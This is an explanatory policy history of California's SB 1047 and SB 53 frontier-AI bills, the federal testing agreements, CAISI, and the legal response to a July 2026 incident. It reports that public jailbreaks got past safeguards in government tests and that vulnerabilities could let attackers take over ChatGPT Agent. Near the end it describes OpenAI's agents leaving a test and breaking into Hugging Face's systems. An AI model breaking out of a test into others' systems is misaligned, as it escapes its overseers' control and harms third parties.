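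Wiener replied the same day in *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (Wiener, 2024), saying that OpenAI's letter "doesn't criticize a single provision of the bill". This was nearly true. OpenAI objected to giving state agencies responsibility for weapons risks, but did not argue that the safety duties were unworkable. Wiener agreed that Congress would ideally handle the matter, but doubted that it would. He pointed out that Californians would have had no data privacy law if the state had waited for Congress, and added that two former national security officials backed the bill.

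Two former OpenAI employees were harsher. On 22 August, in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo (2024) wrote that they had resigned because they no longer trusted the company to develop AI safely. They argued that OpenAI had already promised the White House most of what the bill required, and that the federal measures OpenAI praised would not stop a company from releasing a dangerous product. OpenAI's descriptions of the three bills it endorsed in Congress support their point about the federal measures. One would give the US AI Safety Institute the backing of Congress, another would widen access to AI research resources, and the third was about education.

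Saunders and Kokotajlo called the fear of an exodus from California "contrived", since OpenAI had also talked of leaving Europe over the AI Act and had stayed. Andreessen Horowitz had offered some evidence for the fear, such as Tesla's move to Texas and the products that Apple and Meta had withheld from the EU, but Apple and Meta had acted mainly because of other European laws. Wiener and his allies also argued that leaving would be pointless, because the bill applied to any developer doing business in California. Andreessen Horowitz could find no such rule in the July text. It argued that developers could avoid the bill by moving, and that the bill was unconstitutional anyway because it burdened interstate commerce. A court would probably have had to settle the dispute.

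Lofgren and Eshoo had defended California's privacy and clean air laws against federal interference, but they thought the national interest in AI was large enough that the state should defer to the federal government. Gandhi argued that California did not need to hold back, because Congress could override a state law whenever it passed a better one. Amodei thought federal rules might be best in theory, but he expected serious misuse to become possible within one to three years and feared that Congress would not act in time.

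### What Congress had done by December 2026

Lofgren was more optimistic. When Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, she said Congress and the administration were "both moving on AI governance", according to the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto of Over-Restrictive California AI Bill* (2024). Four months later, President Trump revoked the executive order that much of the federal effort relied on. By early December 2026, more than two years into Amodei's three-year window, Congress had still not passed a law on frontier models.

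Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals that were then pending. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, whereas under SB 1047 the attorney general would have had to ask a court to block one.

- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, would let the government block a dangerous model without setting binding federal safety standards that every developer must meet.
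- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before the release of an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some unintended actions of their models.

None of the federal bills would override stronger state laws, so even if one passed, OpenAI would not get the single set of national rules it had asked for.

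Other politicians in Washington tried to remove state rules before there were federal ones to replace them. In May 2025 a House budget bill included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. More than 30 California legislators from both parties protested, according to the California State Assembly's *Bipartisan Coalition Defends California's Role in Responsible AI Innovation* (2025), and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. That November its supporters tried again through the annual defence bill, while the White House prepared an executive order. In a letter, the California congresswoman Doris Matsui urged Congress to reject both approaches, along with any attempt to withhold federal broadband money from states that regulated AI (Matsui, 2025). In December 2025 Trump signed an order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, though an executive order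 cannot repeal a state law by itself.

Wiener and Amodei were therefore right about the timing, though this does not refute OpenAI's claim that federal agencies know more about weapons. Anthropic still preferred federal rules when it endorsed SB 53, Wiener's next bill on frontier models, in 2025, but it wrote that AI progress "won't wait for consensus in Washington". In the same statement it criticised the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047, a harsher verdict than Amodei had given Newsom in August 2024.

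## The final votes, the testing agreements and what followed

### The votes of 28 and 29 August

The Assembly passed SB 1047 on 28 August 2024 by 48 votes to 16, according to the California Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024). FastDemocracy lists another 15 members as not voting. Two were ill, and the other 13 had answered the roll call that morning. Not voting had much the same effect as voting no, because a bill needs 41 votes, a majority of the Assembly's 80 seats, however many members vote.

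The vote was closer than the official result suggests. In the count announced in the chamber, the bill received 41 votes, exactly the minimum needed to pass, with 9 against. The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) gives the same count. In the transcript published by CalMatters, the presiding officer calls for votes eight times before closing the roll, while three calls were enough for most bills that afternoon. The official figures are higher because members can add their votes later in the day if the result stays the same. In the official count, seven of the 16 opponents were Democrats, and two Republicans voted for the bill.

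Five members spoke, all in favour. Steve Bennett, who presented the bill for Wiener, called it "a light touch" because companies would carry out their own safety checks. Devon Mathis, one of the two Republican supporters, wanted big technology companies to follow at least some rules, and mentioned the danger to power grids and water systems. Jim Wood admitted that he knew very little about AI, but pointed out that Congress had taken five years to follow California in protecting patients from surprise medical bills. Al Muratsuchi had worried that developers would leave the state, but decided that California had to act because Congress would not.

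Bennett also answered the bill's critics, not always accurately. He told members that the bill did not concern what other people did with a model outside the developer's control. No opponent corrected him, although the duty to test and the liability for "materially enabled" harm both covered such misuse.

The bill then went back to the Senate, because both chambers must approve the same text and the Assembly had amended SB 1047 after the Senate passed it in May. On 29 August the Senate accepted the amendments by 30 votes to 9, according to FastDemocracy. The transcript in CalMatters' *Senate Floor* shows that only Wiener spoke and that the chair announced the vote as 29 to 9. Just one senator had voted against the bill in May. Opposition had grown, probably because of the summer's lobbying, even though the bill had become milder in most respects.

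Other AI bills passed more easily that week. SB 942, on labelling AI-generated content, passed the Assembly 73 to 0 and the Senate 34 to 2. The Assembly approved SB 926, on sexual deepfakes, 75 to 0 and AB 2655, on election deepfakes, 59 to 8. Newsom signed all three.

### The testing agreements

On the day of the Senate vote, the US AI Safety Institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The institute, part of the standards agency NIST, had existed for less than a year. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after their release. The institute and the companies would also jointly research how to evaluate a model's capabilities and risks and how to reduce those risks. The institute planned to work closely with the UK AI Safety Institute to suggest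 safety improvements to the companies.

Each agreement was a memorandum of understanding, which sets out how two parties intend to work together but is not a law. The announcement gave the institute no power to delay or block a release, and it set no minimum testing time, no penalties for a company that withheld a model, and no duty to publish the results. Other developers, including Google and Meta, had no such agreement at the time.

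The agreements still went further than the White House commitments of 2023, in which companies promised outside testing without saying who would do it. They also suited OpenAI's argument that the federal government should handle the risks of frontier models. Altman wrote on X that day that it was important for such testing to happen at the national level. But SB 1047 would not have prevented federal testing, and the agreements created none of the bill's duties.

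### The first joint tests

The American and British institutes published their first joint report on 19 November 2024. It covered an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they had tested before its release in October. They assessed its abilities in biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development, as well as its safeguards. They compared it with the previous Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview.

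In the cyber tests, the American institute gave the models 40 public exercises that involved breaking into practice systems or solving similar security puzzles. Claude solved 32.5% of them and o1-preview solved 35%. The British institute used a different set, including exercises it had written. Claude solved 36% of the exercises at the level of a cybersecurity apprentice, and the best comparison model solved 29%. Claude did worse than human experts on most of the biology tasks, but it beat them at interpreting and manipulating DNA and protein sequences.

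The clearest result was that refusal training, which Anthropic had relied on in its argument for developers' liability, was still easy to defeat, even in a closed model. The American testers tried publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse, and most of them worked. The British institute also routinely got past the safeguards.

The report on OpenAI's o1 followed on 18 December, about two weeks after the model's release. The institutes tested o1's abilities in biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development, but this time they did not test its safeguards. The model solved 45% of the 40 public cyber exercises, including three cryptography problems that no other model had solved, while the best comparison model solved 35%. On most other tasks, o1 performed about as well as the comparison models.

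The institutes had limited time for both tests and warned that more work might reveal further capabilities. They did not judge whether either model was safe to release. The reports showed that government testers could get access to a model before its release and find real weaknesses, but not that their findings would change a company's decision to release it.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

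The agreements survived Trump's revocation of the executive order behind the institute. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre would be the industry's main contact in government for voluntary testing, and would concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would also assess foreign AI systems. The British institute had changed its name to the AI Security Institute in February.

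The work with both companies continued. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. Together they could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. Anthropic also reported that government testers had found several ways around its safeguards. In these cases the companies acted on the testers' findings, but only their own accounts were public.

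In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the earlier ones to reflect the new administration's priorities. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. The programme had grown beyond the two companies of August 2024, but as of December 2026 no federal statute required developers to take part or allowed CAISI to stop a release.

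### The veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, one day before his deadline. His main objection, which the law firm Foley (2024) also singled out, was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote in his veto message that this could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored how people used a model. It would apply strict standards to a large model even when it performed basic functions, but not to a small one used for critical decisions.

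Newsom disagreed with OpenAI that states should leave AI regulation to the federal government. He wrote that California might well have to act alone if Congress did nothing, and that the state could not wait for a catastrophe. But he wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do, and he asked a group of experts, including Li, to help develop them.

Wiener called the veto a setback for public oversight of large companies. He said developers of very powerful technology faced no binding restrictions, because the companies' voluntary commitments were unenforceable and Congress was paralysed. He also thought the governor had contradicted himself by complaining that the bill went both too far and not far enough. He said it was "patently absurd" to suggest that the bill lacked an empirical basis, given the researchers who had helped write it.

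Newsom had a point about size, because training compute is only a proxy for danger. His complaint about basic functions was weaker, because the bill's safety duties concerned critical harm, and a model that mostly writes emails may still be able to help someone attack a power grid. Overriding the veto would have required two-thirds of each chamber, including 54 votes in the Assembly, six more than the bill had received.

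### SB 53

Newsom's experts published their final report in June 2025. It recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies would disclose how they manage risks and outsiders would be able to check those disclosures. Wiener already had a smaller AI bill, SB 53, before the legislature. In July he drew on the report to expand it into a transparency bill for the largest developers, a change he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect in January 2026.

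The table compares the two, using the official analysis of SB 53 in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those with a model above 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute | Those with a model above 10^26 operations; most duties only with yearly revenue above $500 million |
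| Transparency | Redacted safety and security protocol and audit reports | Redacted safety framework and a report on each new model |
| Liability | Duty of reasonable care to prevent critical harm | No such duty; penalties for breaking disclosure rules or the company's own framework |
| Dangerous models | No release if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban on release |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
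| Shutdown | Developer must be able to stop the model | No such duty |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life or of serious injury |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, and bars them from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. But each developer decides what its framework should require, so a company with a weak framework can comply fully. Under SB 1047, a court could have found that the same plan fell short of reasonable care.

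The law also does not address Newsom's main objection to SB 1047. It uses the same compute threshold, and its revenue test exempts smaller companies from most duties even if they train a very large model. Newsom probably signed it because its obligations are lighter than SB 1047's.

The bill lost several provisions in the legislature. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry, and the committee's analysis attributes the changes to "opposition concerns". Late amendments removed audits due to start in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and excluded contractors from the whistleblower protections. Another amendment narrowed certain kinds of reportable incident to those that caused harm.

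Anthropic therefore got much of what California had refused it in August 2024, including more time to report incidents and the removal of checks on computing-cluster customers.

A year after the law passed, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) described it as a way to gather evidence for later rules and noted that New York and Illinois had adopted similar frameworks. The paper is favourable on the whole, but it calls for stronger outside evaluation and for the government to receive enough information about serious incidents. By then it was already clear in California how an incident could fall outside the law.

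### The break-in of July 2026

Pho reports that California said the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (*California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026).

This is unsurprising, because the break-in, though serious, was not the kind of event that SB 53 defines as a "critical safety incident." Losing control of a model qualifies only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also qualifies, but the risk must be one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count even if no one is hurt, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

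SB 1047 would probably have covered the incident. This is an inference from the bill's wording, since it never became law and no court interpreted it. Agents that leave a test and enter another company's systems seem to fit two types of safety incident in the California Legislature's final text: a model acting without a user's request, and the failure of important controls. OpenAI's models were also very likely large and expensive enough for the bill to cover them.

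The incident might not have met the further condition that it "demonstrably" increase the risk of critical harm. OpenAI could have argued that the break-in revealed an existing danger without increasing it, and that Hugging Face was not critical infrastructure. The state could have answered that agents acting outside their developer's control were themselves an added risk. If the state was right, OpenAI would have had to report the incident.

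SB 1047's ban on using dangerous models would probably not have stopped the test, because it did not apply to reasonable evaluation. But the attorney general could have sued if OpenAI had neglected the bill's duties on shutdown and safeguards. It is impossible to know whether any of this would have prevented the break-in.

### California's response

Pho reported that Wiener thought the episode showed Newsom should have signed the original bill. OpenAI had wanted states to leave regulation of frontier models to the federal government, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

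On 18 September 2026 Newsom ordered two state agencies to recommend changes to the law, some of which resembled parts of the bill he had vetoed. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, lists four subjects:

- outside safety evaluators at AI companies
- independent verification of the companies' safety frameworks
- a "kill switch" for shutting down certain programs in an emergency
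- wider incident reporting, covering "a range of loss-of-control incidents"

The order only called for recommendations, due on 16 November, so it did not itself restore any part of SB 1047. The recommendations could form the basis of a special session of the legislature, but Newsom's term ends in January 2027, so his successor may have to decide what to do with them.

California also sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The state could therefore bring a case without SB 1047, as Bennett had implied when he told the Assembly that developers were already liable under ordinary law. But with the bill, the state could have relied on a duty of care written specifically for frontier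 models, and a court could have measured OpenAI's conduct against a safety protocol.
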